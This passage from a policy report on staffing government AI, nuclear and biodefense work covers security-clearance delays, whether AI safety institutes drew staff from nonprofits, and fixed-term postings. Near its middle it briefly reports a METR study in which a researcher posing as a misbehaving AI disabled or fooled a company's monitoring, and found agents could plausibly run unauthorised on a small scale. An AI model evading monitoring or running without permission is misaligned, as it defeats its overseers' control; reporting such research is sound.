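| Energy Department L | Secret information and less sensitive nuclear information | US citizens, with rare exceptions |
| Energy Department Q | Top Secret information and nuclear weapons design | US citizens |
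| UK Security Check | Secret information regularly, Top Secret occasionally under supervision | Usually two to five years in the UK |
| UK Developed Vetting | Top Secret information regularly, and the most sensitive nuclear material | Usually ten years or more in the UK |

The UK rules depend more on residence because the checks rely heavily on British records, which contain little about recent arrivals. A short stay does not automatically disqualify an applicant. The Welsh Youth Parliament's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020), written for applicants to vetted posts, says the checks must produce enough information to support a decision. The government's *Vetting explained* says vetting officers also ask about nationality and foreign connections, especially with countries that have difficult relations with the UK.

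### How long a clearance takes

The newest US figures cover April to June 2026 and two tiers of investigation, moderate risk (which includes Secret and L) and high risk (which includes Top Secret and Q). Both tiers include some jobs that involve no classified information. The recruitment website ClearanceJobs reported the figures in the last row, which DCSA gave to defence contractors later in the year.

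| Stage | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work | 11 days | 24 days |
| Investigation only, all cases | 57 days | 82 days |
| Whole process, fastest 90 percent (projected) | 82 days | 146 days |
| Official goal for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |
| Whole process for defence contractors' staff, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |

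Contractors' staff seem to wait much longer, but part of the gap arises because the government used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases and is now starting to count them all. Of the 243 days contractors' staff waited for a Top Secret clearance, the investigation took 97 and the decision afterwards took 126. More investigators would not shorten the decision, which is the largest part of the wait. These figures do not cover the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff get their clearances from the Energy Department.

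The average wait for the high-risk tier fell from 220 days in summer 2025 to 148 in early 2026. The improvement may not last, because the number of pending investigations has begun to rise again. It fell from 259,000 in summer 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 by mid-year. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives a higher mid-year figure of over 152,000, without explaining the difference. It attributes the increase partly to continuous vetting. Cases in which an alert needed a proper investigation tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000, so checks on existing staff are now competing with checks on new hires.

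The UK no longer publishes comparable data. Its vetting service used to aim to finish 85 percent of SC cases within 25 days and 85 percent of DV cases within 95. After the pandemic, it finished only 7 percent of DV cases on time in April 2022 and 15 percent of the lower-level cases that September, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*.

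Ministers now say that the service meets its targets, but they refuse to give detailed figures, arguing in *Defence* (Jarvis, 2026) that these could reveal how the safeguards work. Officials regularly review the targets, so outsiders cannot be sure that the old ones still apply. Australia, a close intelligence partner, does publish figures. Its vetting agency, AGSVA, reported in November 2026 that its first level of "negative vetting", which covers secret information, had taken 70 days over the previous year, exactly its target.

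### Why GAO calls the US system high-risk

GAO keeps a list of government programmes that are especially vulnerable to waste or failure, or that need major reform. It added the clearance process in January 2018 because of long delays, problems with computer systems, and a lack of measures for the quality of investigations.

The computer problems go back to 2015, when intruders broke into the personnel office's systems and compromised data on more than 22 million people, including vetting files. The Defense Department began building a replacement in 2016 and expected to finish it in 2019, but now expects to finish in 2027. *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026), reports that the government had spent $2.4 billion on the new and old systems by 2024 and plans to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Officials have also postponed completion of the wider vetting reform, which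 depends on the new system, from 2026 to 2028.

GAO also found that the government lacked accurate data on how long clearances took. It recalculated about 300 statistics that seven agencies, including the Energy Department, had reported for one quarter of 2024, and found that 63 percent were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the timeliness figures, 86 percent were wrong, a third of them by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors came from one calculation method, which made clearances look faster than they were in much of the data published from 2020 to 2024. Officials told GAO that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards. The recent improvement is therefore probably real, since the figures before and after it both date from after the correction.

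### Which posts need a clearance first

Nuclear weapons work has the strictest requirements. In the US, people cannot start training for critical posts until they have a clearance. In the UK, anyone who needs frequent and uncontrolled access to the most sensitive nuclear material must have Developed Vetting (DV). The Ministry of Defence Police requires a Security Check (SC) for every new officer, and DV for those posted to guard sites such as the Atomic Weapons Establishment, according to its *UK Security Vetting (UKSV)*.

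Most biodefense staff can probably start without a clearance, since tracing an outbreak or judging a vaccine trial rarely involves secrets. People who handle the most dangerous pathogens in US laboratories need FBI approval, which is separate from a clearance. Clearances matter more for the smaller group who assess what hostile states or terrorists might be making. Some jobs fall in between. *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, an IT Job Board advertisement for a role in AI and biology, asked for someone comfortable with "classified constraints" but listed an existing SC or DV clearance only as an advantage.

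Clearance requirements vary most among AI posts, even within one employer. Everyone at the UK AI Security Institute goes through a basic check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record, and some roles need nothing more. In one research advertisement, reposted on a jobs website, the institute preferred candidates eligible for an SC and said they might later need DV. But appointment to the institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* post, advertised in July 2026, was conditional on getting an SC, perhaps because a security engineer helps protect everyone else's data. An AI security post at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, went further and required eligibility for DV.

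Cybersecurity agencies have less freedom to let people start on open research. In September 2026, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to its acting director, Nick Andersen (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). That is about seven times the staff of the US AI testing centre. CISA was trying to rebuild after cuts in 2025. Another drawback of dismissing cleared staff is that their replacements have to wait for clearance.

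### Specialists who are new to Britain

The UK institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but it cannot give all of them the same access. According to its *Careers* page, Security Check (SC) clearance usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence, and Developed Vetting (DV) at least ten. The security engineering post required five years for SC, so the SC requirement also varies between jobs.

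Suppose a researcher leaves a company in San Francisco and moves to London in January 2027. They would usually become eligible for SC clearance in January 2029 at the earliest, and for DV in 2037. A 24-month appointment, like some the institute has made, would end just as they qualified for SC.

Experts waiting for clearance could still do useful work, because much of the institute's research involves no state secrets. But they would miss the meetings where officials compare a model's abilities with intelligence about who might misuse it, and those officials may have to rely on a colleague's summary of the research. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that lengthy and restrictive clearance procedures can stop experts without a long history in Britain from sharing what they know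 in classified settings.

The citizenship rule for US federal jobs would often prevent the American centre from hiring a foreign researcher whom the UK institute could employ with limited access, so the US loses such researchers earlier in the hiring process.

### Candidates who give up

The council that oversees US vetting admits that many qualified people have given up on government jobs because of the process. It does not publish how many, so the effect has to be estimated.

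As an illustration, if 5 percent of the candidates still waiting withdrew each month, about 86 of every 100 would remain after three months (100 × 0.95³) and 63 after nine (100 × 0.95⁹). To hire 100 people, the agency would need to make about 117 offers if the wait was three months and 159 if it was nine. At the same rate, CISA's 250 recruits would fall to about 214 after three more months, or 158 after nine.

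The 5 percent monthly rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 2 percent withdrew each month, 83 of 100 candidates would remain after nine months. A constant rate is also too simple, because the candidates with the best alternatives are likely to leave first. An agency could therefore lose more talent than the number of withdrawals suggests. A frontier AI researcher can get another offer within days, but very few other employers hire nuclear weapons designers.

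If no candidates withdrew, a long wait for security clearances would delay new employees' arrival but not permanently reduce the number an agency could hire. An agency that made ten offers a month would still gain ten employees a month once the first group had arrived. The delay does the most harm when an agency suddenly needs staff, as in a pandemic or after a new AI model turns out to be unexpectedly dangerous.

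### Ways to shorten the wait

The most common remedy is to let people start before the final decision. US agencies can make a preliminary decision from the candidate's form, fingerprints and the most informative record checks while the full investigation continues. About 80 percent of the people being vetted can start work this way, although the estimate is uncertain because only about half of the agencies had supplied data. A preliminary decision alone does not give access to classified files, but an agency can also grant an interim clearance, which gives temporary access and which the agency can withdraw if the investigation finds a problem.

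Starting new hires before their clearances are granted only helps if they have worthwhile work that doesn't require one. Keeping a team's work unclassified, as the UK institute does with much of its research, helps provide this. The drawback is that an employer can end up with two groups of staff, and the group without clearances cannot be told why some of its results matter.

Transferring an existing clearance within the Defense Department takes up to two days. There are no reliable figures for transfers between departments, and in June 2026 GAO still considered the computer systems for such transfers a priority for improvement, according to ExecutiveGov. Better transfers would help someone moving from Los Alamos to a federal office, but most AI researchers have no clearance to transfer.

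Governments could instead clear some specialists before a post opens. The UK rules already allow an SC for people who could not make reasonable progress in their careers without one. The US Defense Department's records include many people who are eligible for access but do not currently have it. A reserve of 300 AI and biosecurity experts would add only 0.015 percent to the roughly two million investigations DCSA does each year. But every additional person who knows secrets is another possible target for a foreign intelligence service, so agencies should give reserve members no access until they are needed.

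Faster processing would help both agencies and applicants. In the US, 39 agencies now use a system that decides the simpler cases automatically. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is also trying to use AI for what one official called "little tiny decisions", which then go to a human. In the UK, departments have been able to request accelerated vetting for up to 3 percent of their cases. If the government considers AI testing urgent, it could reserve some of those places for the institute.

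### The case for strict checks

Strict checks are worth some delay because one bad appointment can do more harm than many good ones can offset. A weapons laboratory holds designs that would help another country build a bomb. An AI institute may have unreleased models, sometimes with their safeguards removed, and working methods for bypassing the safeguards on other models. Foreign intelligence services have reason to recruit or blackmail someone with that access. Vetting can reveal large debts, hidden foreign ties or false statements, though it cannot identify everyone who poses a risk.

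Two recent audits show that letting employees start before vetting is complete is safe only if the employer enforces its rules when a check finds a problem. Airport workers received security badges before their background checks were complete, and some kept active badges for months despite disqualifying notices (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). An inspector general also reported that dozens of US immigration employees had stayed in sensitive posts despite security concerns, a finding the Department of Homeland Security disputed (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). Neither audit shows that anyone betrayed a secret.

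The best-known British case concerns political pressure. The government's *Documents relating to the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* confirm that the Foreign Office gave Mandelson, the government's choice as ambassador to Washington, Developed Vetting clearance against the advice of the vetting service. Sir Oliver Robbins, then the ministry's most senior official, told MPs that the focus had been on getting Mandelson to Washington quickly. He insisted that staff had still completed the vetting to the usual standard, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

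In April 2026 the government suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule the vetting service. It then extended the suspension to all departments until Sir Adrian Fulford, a former judge, finished a review, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary business. While the suspension lasts, a department cannot clear a specialist against the vetting service's advice, even if it thinks the person's unusual skills justify the risk. This could affect the AI institute more than most employers, since people who have spent their careers abroad are harder to check.

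Strict checks do not have to be slow. The average time for a US high-risk investigation, again leaving out the slowest tenth, fell from 157 days to 67 in the three quarters to June 2026. Cases had probably spent most of those extra 90 days waiting in a queue, and shortening a queue costs money but need not lower the standard. But without good measures of quality, as GAO pointed out in 2018, the government cannot easily show that faster investigations find as much as slower ones did.

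## Whether the AI institutes took staff from nonprofit groups

Before the UK and US set up their AI institutes, a few nonprofit groups already tested advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institutes needed people with the same skills, so they may have reduced the nonprofits' output by hiring people who would otherwise have worked there. The institutes hired at least a few people from nonprofits. But two of the best-known testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, grew while the institutes were hiring. A third group, Redwood Research, shrank, and it is unclear why.

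### Where the senior recruits came from

The table sorts 13 senior recruits by the kind of employer they had before.

| Previous employer | UK institute | US centre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit | Rumman Chowdhury | Paul Christiano, Chris Fall |
| Company | Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung, Pawan Mudigonda | Collin Burns |
| University | Yarin Gal, David Krueger, Chris Summerfield | |
| Government | Adam Beaumont, Ollie Ilott | Elizabeth Kelly |

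It leaves out Henry de Zoete, who had been a technology founder and a government adviser. It also leaves out four people who took mainly management and policy posts at the US centre in 2024.

Christiano's move to the US centre is the clearest case of a nonprofit losing someone to an AI institute. After leaving OpenAI in 2021, he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI systems act in line with human interests. ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023, so METR did not lose its leader when he joined the government. ARC had five full-time researchers in August 2025, more than a year after he left. No count from before his departure appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the group shrank.

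The other two nonprofit recruits are weaker evidence. According to Buckley (2024), in *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, Chowdhury came from Humane Intelligence, which evaluates the social harms of AI. She stepped back within about four months, partly to continue her other projects. Fall came from MITRE, which is not mainly an AI safety group.

Leaving out Fall, only 2 of the 13 came from nonprofits that study AI risks. But a list of prominent people is a poor guide to the rest of the staff. The UK's AI Security Institute says its more than 100 technical staff have experience from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", but it does not publish the proportions. By September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce had hired from the nonprofits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, but it did not publish how many people came from each.

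Even a small share of the institutes' staff could be a large loss to the nonprofits. If the two institutes have about 130 technical staff and 2 in 13 of them came from nonprofit AI groups, that would be 20 people, one more than Apollo's estimated staff in September 2025. The true share could be higher, because an engineer leaving a small nonprofit usually attracts less attention than a well-known researcher leaving Google DeepMind. It could be lower, because many junior recruits probably came straight from university.

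A person's last employer also does not show what they would have done if the institute had not hired them. Irving came from Google DeepMind, so he looks like a loss to a company, but if he was about to leave anyway, he might have joined a nonprofit. His recollection in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) makes that less likely: when he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company. A doctoral student who chose the institute over an offer from METR would be a clearer loss to nonprofits, but the records would list the student as a recruit from a university.

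### Where people went afterwards

Irving is also the clearest example of someone moving from an institute to a nonprofit. He joined the UK institute in April 2024 and announced two years later that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to start a nonprofit alignment research group there and remain an adviser to the institute.

His time in government seems to have made him more interested in nonprofit work. He now calls his earlier view of independent research "a bad take". Some work still needs deep access to models that only a company can provide, but he thinks company safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies and that outside groups could try others. If his new group succeeds, the nonprofit sector will have gained a senior researcher who moved from a company to the government before joining it. The new group will also need staff, and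 some of the best-qualified people work at the institute.

In 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation said he remained a senior technical adviser at the US centre but would take no part in OpenAI matters or in any model evaluations. Evaluating models is the centre's main work, and NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* had described his original job as designing and running such tests, so the centre has lost his help with the task it hired him for.

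Other known departures, such as Krueger's return to academia and Beaumont's return to GCHQ, added little to the staff of nonprofit research groups. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the UK department's first frontier AI researcher, also left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Too few cases are known to tell whether more people move from nonprofits to the institutes or in the opposite direction.

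### Nonprofit headcounts from 2023 to 2026

The nonprofits' size is the best evidence on whether they suffered. The table's September 2025 figures are estimates from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

| Group | Number of people | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | 31 | September 2025 |
| METR | 35 | August 2026 |
| Apollo Research | 19 | September 2025 |
| Apollo Research | about 35 | Mid-2026 |
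| FAR AI | 15 | September 2025 |
| ARC | 5 full-time researchers | August 2025 |
| Redwood Research | 38 | 2022 |

METR and Apollo both became separate organisations in 2023, the year the institutes began. Together they had about 50 people in 2025 and about 70 by summer 2026. The UK institute's technical staff grew quickly over much of the same period, so its hiring did not stop the two groups from growing, though it might have slowed their growth.

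Apollo is the more telling case because its main office, like the UK institute's, is in London. Its staff seems to have almost doubled in less than a year, although part of the increase may come from comparing an outsider's estimate with the group's own figure. Apollo should have struggled to hire if the institute were exhausting the local supply of evaluators. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) also reports that the group had opened an office in San Francisco with three people and wanted at least ten there by the end of the year.

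However, Apollo stopped being a nonprofit in January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and raised money from investors. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It still does research, but now also sells software that monitors AI coding agents. The nonprofit sector therefore lost most of one of its main testing groups to the private sector, a much larger loss than any known move to an institute.

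METR has grown more slowly. It added about four people in the year to August 2026, an increase of 13 percent, though its leaders wanted to add far more. Its output did not fall. In mid-2025 it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The next year it published a much broader study, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from a company that was actively looking for it.

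For the same study, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so it would be much harder for a current AI model, whose reasoning companies can read. Few nonprofits could have arranged this kind of access in 2023.

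### Why Redwood Research shrank

Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, is the only one of these groups with a clear decline. It had 38 employees in 2022, according to Intellispect, a website that compiles information on charities. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* show how its finances changed:

| Year | Donations | Total spending | Salaries |
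| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $5.1 million |
| 2023 | $9.4 million | $12.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 2024 | under $10,000 | $2.9 million | $0.7 million |

Four members of Redwood's technical staff left between June and November 2023, while the Taskforce was recruiting its first team, which included someone from Redwood. The timing fits the claim that the institutes took Redwood's staff, but the filings do not record where the four went. Even if all four had joined the Taskforce, they would account for only 4 of the 38 employees, leaving most of the decline unexplained.

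Some of the jobs that disappeared from Redwood's accounts were probably at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Redwood employed Constellation's head of operations in 2022. In 2023 a related organisation also paid him and two other senior people at Redwood, which suggests that Redwood was separating the office from its research. If so, many of those jobs continued elsewhere.

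The 2024 accounts probably understate Redwood's size, too. Almost all the salaries went to three people, so some of the other $2.2 million in spending may have paid researchers who worked as contractors. Redwood ended 2023 with $8.3 million in net assets and could have afforded a larger team for a while, so its leaders may have chosen to keep the group small.

Redwood also lost people to METR. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists Tao Lin, who was on Redwood's technical staff in 2022, among METR's best-paid employees in 2024. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist that year, had joined METR's technical staff by November 2026. These moves hurt Redwood but did not shrink the nonprofit sector.

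### Competition for staff

Beth Barnes, who leads METR, told Business Insider in 2026 that her group could raise the money it needed but was held back by a shortage of qualified people. She would ideally make the team several times larger, according to a summary in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. METR's 2024 accounts are consistent with her claim about funding, showing income of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million.

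Barnes described a general shortage of researchers. No leader of a nonprofit testing group appears to have blamed the institutes publicly. Their silence is weak evidence, because nonprofits have reason to stay on good terms with governments that fund them and use their work. But METR's salaries suggest that it regards AI companies as its main rivals:

- METR advertised $158,000 to $365,000 for a research scientist in 2024, according to METR's hiring page.
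- By 2026 the range was $286,000 to $503,000 for a similar technical job in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.
- Staff at the UK institute, other than senior leaders, can earn up to about $195,000.

METR also describes its pay as competitive with the top AI laboratories. Its lowest figure is far above what most institute staff can earn, so the institutes cannot have forced it to offer these salaries, and competition from companies is a more likely cause.

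Still, pay alone does not show whether the institutes took staff from nonprofits. People who accept a government salary have shown that they will give up money to work on AI safety, so a nonprofit could hope to recruit them. METR can pay more than the institutes but may still lose a candidate who wants to advise ministers. Irving praised the institute's access to "very senior government decision makers" and urged experienced research directors to apply for his old job. Very few people can do that job, and a nonprofit would want to hire them too.

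Competition for junior staff is probably less of a problem. METR reported "strong interest from candidates" in the spring of 2026 and hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes. A group can have many applicants and still lack people with enough experience to lead difficult projects, so this does not necessarily conflict with what Barnes said a few weeks later. METR wrote its report for donors, who like to hear that hiring is going well, and Barnes had reason to use an interview to encourage applications.

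GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, says it also trained a record 74 people through its three-month fellowship in 2025. The institutes can hire some of these newcomers with little harm to nonprofits, which do not have jobs for all of them.

### What the institutes gave back

The institutes also gave nonprofits work, money and free software. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists the Taskforce's first nine partners, announced in September 2023. Five were nonprofits: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project and RAND. Apollo joined that autumn, and by February 2024 Hogarth counted more than 20 partners.

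The value of these early contracts does not appear to be public. A contract brings a small nonprofit money, but its researchers have to spend time on the government's questions. It helps most when the government can use the results in a way the nonprofit could not, such as running a new test on an unreleased model.

Some of the support has lasted. METR lists the UK institute among its funders and partners. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the EU AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR depends mainly on private donors, but public funding is especially useful to it because it takes no money from AI companies.

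The largest known source of grants is the Alignment Project, a group of funders that the UK institute brought together. In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that it was distributing up to £15 million, according to Westminster Brief. That is about $20 million, roughly two and a half times what METR spent in 2024. But some of the money comes from funders other than the institute, and because the project supports work in many disciplines, much of it may go to universities. If METR already has enough money, a grant will not replace a senior researcher who has left for the government.

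Free software, such as the UK institute's Inspect, may help more, because institutes and nonprofits can spend less time building the same tools. METR has in turn released Hawk, its system for running very large numbers of evaluations, which at least one government unit now uses.

The institutes may also have increased demand for the nonprofits' work. Apollo opened a Washington office in June 2026 in response to growing interest from the US government, and GovAI reported more requests for advice from governments and companies. But AI was advancing rapidly, so officials would probably have wanted more advice even without the institutes.

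### Data that would settle the question

The public record only partly supports the claim that the institutes took staff from nonprofit groups. They hired the founder of at least one nonprofit and an unknown number of less prominent researchers. There is no good evidence that these hires reduced the output of nonprofit testing groups as a whole, and AI companies seem to have been much stronger competitors for staff.

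The institutes could provide most of the missing evidence without naming anyone. They know where each technical employee worked before, and could ask recruits which job they would otherwise have taken. The answers would distinguish a researcher who turned down METR from one who would have stayed at Google DeepMind. The institutes could also publish how many former employees went to nonprofits, companies, universities or other parts of government.

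Nonprofits have the rest of the evidence. METR, Apollo and Redwood could publish their headcounts for each year since 2023 and say how many candidates turned down their job offers to join an institute instead. Losing one candidate to lead a research team might matter more than losing ten for junior jobs, so the figures would need to be separate for senior and junior posts.

The UK institute's apparent pause in technical hiring in November 2026 offers another test. If the institute had been taking many people from nonprofits, candidates should accept nonprofits' offers more often during the pause, particularly in London. The nonprofits would have to compare those acceptance rates with those from 2024 and 2025, when the institute was growing quickly, and allow for any change in how many people the AI companies were hiring.

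## Short government postings and what becomes of the people

A tour of duty is a government posting with a planned end, usually after one to five years. Tours bring in people who would not take a permanent government job, but an agency that relies on tours has to keep hiring and training replacements. Tours suit work that a newcomer can learn within weeks or months, such as testing AI models, much better than work that takes years to learn, such as designing warheads.

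### The legal routes

The simplest routes into short government postings are fixed-term appointments, such as some at the UK AI Security Institute, and secondments, in which another organisation lends staff to the government.

The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies. Companies are not eligible, so Google could not lend a researcher to the US AI testing centre this way.

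A staff loan can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The two employers negotiate who pays the salary. Their agreement should guarantee that the person can return to the same job or a comparable one. OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on loan, which protects the home employer from losing them.

Agencies seldom use staff loans. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) reviewed the Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the General Services Administration, and found that people on loan made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce at each. The Energy Department took in only 70 people on loan in the five years to fiscal 2020. Officials found loans quicker to arrange than ordinary hires, but said many managers did not know about them. Nobody knows how many loans there are across the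 government, because OPM's records are incomplete. OPM rejected GAO's recommendation to collect better data.

Outside funders can also pay for a placement. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs fellowships that put scientists in Congress and federal agencies, usually for a year or two. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon fellowship specialises in emerging technologies such as AI and biotechnology. These schemes help offices that can't afford to hire all the staff they need. But they give a funder some influence over which subjects get expert staff, even if it never tells a fellow what to say.

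### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year postings, as Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reported. It is much larger than earlier schemes. The Biden administration's AI hiring campaign brought in about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 class, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

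Most Tech Force members are engineers early in their careers. More than 100 experienced managers are supposed to come from partner companies, which include Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. The companies guarantee that employees they lend can return to their jobs, according to PYMNTS's *OSTP Official Lays Out Details on White House AI Initiatives* (2026).

Hiring has been slower than planned. OPM had hired about 200 people by May 2026, but only 10 of them had started work. About 500 were working by mid-November, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that it took too long to get recruits started. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and was put on temporary administrative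 leave because of it.

The scheme's structure may also slow it down. OPM finds and assesses the candidates, but each agency has to hire and pay its own. LawAI notes that an older scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows, divided the work in a similar way. In the ten years before it closed in 2025, an average of half its finalists never got a federal job.

Most of Tech Force's planned work is modernising government computer systems and helping agencies use AI. The list of projects does not include testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, although LawAI argues that this would fit the scheme and attract good applicants. Ten Tech Force engineers would increase the US AI testing centre's staff by more than a quarter, but the centre would have to pay their salaries from its own small budget.

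### What turnover costs

Suppose an agency has 100 posts, and each new employee produces nothing useful for six months and then works at full capacity. If everyone stays for two years, the agency must hire 50 people a year. Each is productive for 18 months out of 24, so the agency gets 75 percent of the work 100 fully trained people could do. If everyone stays for five years, it needs only 20 hires a year and gets 90 percent (54 months out of 60).

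Once trained, people on two-year tours would therefore have to be 20 percent more productive than the five-year staff to do the same amount of work (90 ÷ 75 = 1.2). A leading AI researcher who would never take a permanent government job could easily be that much more productive, but a recent graduate probably would not be.

The result depends heavily on how long the job takes to learn:

| Time before someone is productive | One-year stay | Two-year stay | Five-year stay | Twenty-year career |
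| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 92% | 96% | 98% | almost 100% |
| Six months | 50% | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| Three years | 0% | 0% | 40% | 85% |

The last row roughly matches the position of a nuclear weapons scientist, who needs a clearance and then years of training. The first row is closer to the position of an experienced AI tester working on unclassified research.

These figures leave out vacancies and the time new people take from their colleagues. Posts often stand empty between one person and the next, and a three-month gap would reduce the agency's output to 67 percent with two-year stays and 86 percent with five-year stays. At any moment, 25 of the 100 staff are still learning if people stay for two years, compared with 10 if they stay for five. If each learner needs a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, the agency loses the work of another five people with two-year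 stays and another two with five-year stays.

However, the calculation does not account for skills going out of date. This can happen quickly in AI, where someone who left a company five years ago may know little about how it builds models today.

The IAEA accepts regular turnover by policy. Its statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, and it normally limits professional staff to seven years. If all 1,136 of its professionals stayed the full seven years, it would have to replace about 160 a year. Even if each spent the first six months only learning the job, the agency would still get 93 percent of their capacity, so the limit reduces routine work only slightly. Losing inspectors who have followed one country's nuclear programme for years probably does more harm.

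### Where alumni went

A one-year fellowship gives an agency little finished work, so its value depends mainly on what the fellows do afterwards. The NNSA Graduate Fellowship and the CDC's Epidemic Intelligence Service, which trains disease detectives, have published figures on what their fellows went on to do. The Tech Force is too new to have alumni.

| Scheme | Length | Most recent class | Published figure for alumni |
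| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NNSA Graduate Fellowship | One year | 72, started in 2025 | About 85% left for jobs connected to national security |
| Epidemic Intelligence Service | Two years | 40, due to start in 2026 | About 90% continued in public health |

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) runs the NNSA scheme, which mainly takes people with master's degrees and places most of them in NNSA offices and a few in the State and Commerce departments. Of the 65 fellows who finished in 2025, about 70 percent took jobs connected to national security, according to PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration Graduate Fellowship Program Class of 2024–2025 Annual Report*. PNNL did not know where some of the others had gone, so the true share could be higher.

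The 85 percent figure covers more than 800 alumni over three decades, but it records only the first job each took after leaving. Someone who joined Los Alamos and quit after a year would still count toward it. Some alumni have clearly stayed in the field. PNNL (2026) names one who is now a senior NNSA official responsible for securing nuclear material around the world, but a list of successful alumni cannot show how many others left the field.

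Even at the higher rate, a class of 72 would supply only about 60 people. NNSA's contractors need roughly 4,800 new employees a year just to replace those who leave, so the scheme can make a difference mainly in NNSA's much smaller federal offices.

The Epidemic Intelligence Service has published several figures for the share of its graduates who stay in public health. The 90 percent on CDC's *What's Next?* page seems to come from a 2023 survey of three classes, in which 156 of 200 graduates answered at least some questions. The true share could be anywhere from 70 percent, if none of the 44 who did not reply still worked in public health, to 92 percent, if all of them did. People who have left a profession are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, so 90 percent may be too high. CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service* (2025) gives 97 percent for "recent graduates" but does not explain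 whom it counts.

Personnel records are better evidence than surveys because they include people who don't respond to surveys. *Characterizing the Role of International Graduates of the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Temate-Tiagueu, Winquist and colleagues, 2023) used them to follow 85 foreign officers from the classes of 2009 to 2017. After the training, 65 (76 percent) worked at the CDC for at least six months. Those 65 stayed a median of 5.2 years, including the two years of training, so half had left within about three years of finishing. Foreign officers may have special reasons to stay, such as visas, though the paper reports that Americans joined the CDC at a similar rate.

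Winquist and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*, looked at 353 people in five kinds of leadership post and found that 185 of them, or 52 percent, were alumni of the service. The share was 90 percent in one kind of post, held by epidemiologists whom the CDC sends to state and city health departments. Without that post, the overall share falls to about 42 percent, which is still impressive for such a small scheme. The study does not show what share of alumni became leaders, and it cannot show whether the training made them leaders or the CDC had selected people who would have succeeded anyway.

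A German scheme for training epidemiologists has a lower figure. Of 91 graduates who answered a survey for *Thirty years of an advanced field epidemiology training programme*, 64 (70 percent) were working in the country's public health services. The German scheme may still keep as many people, since its figure covers only current jobs in government health services, while the CDC counts anything related to public health.

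The American service took an average of 79 officers a year from 2009 to 2017, but only 47 in 2025 and 40 in 2026, according to the CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026). Applications fell from an average of 487 a year to 274. The recent cuts at the CDC may have discouraged applicants, but they cannot be the only reason classes shrank, because the 2024 class already had only 48 officers.

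### The case for tours

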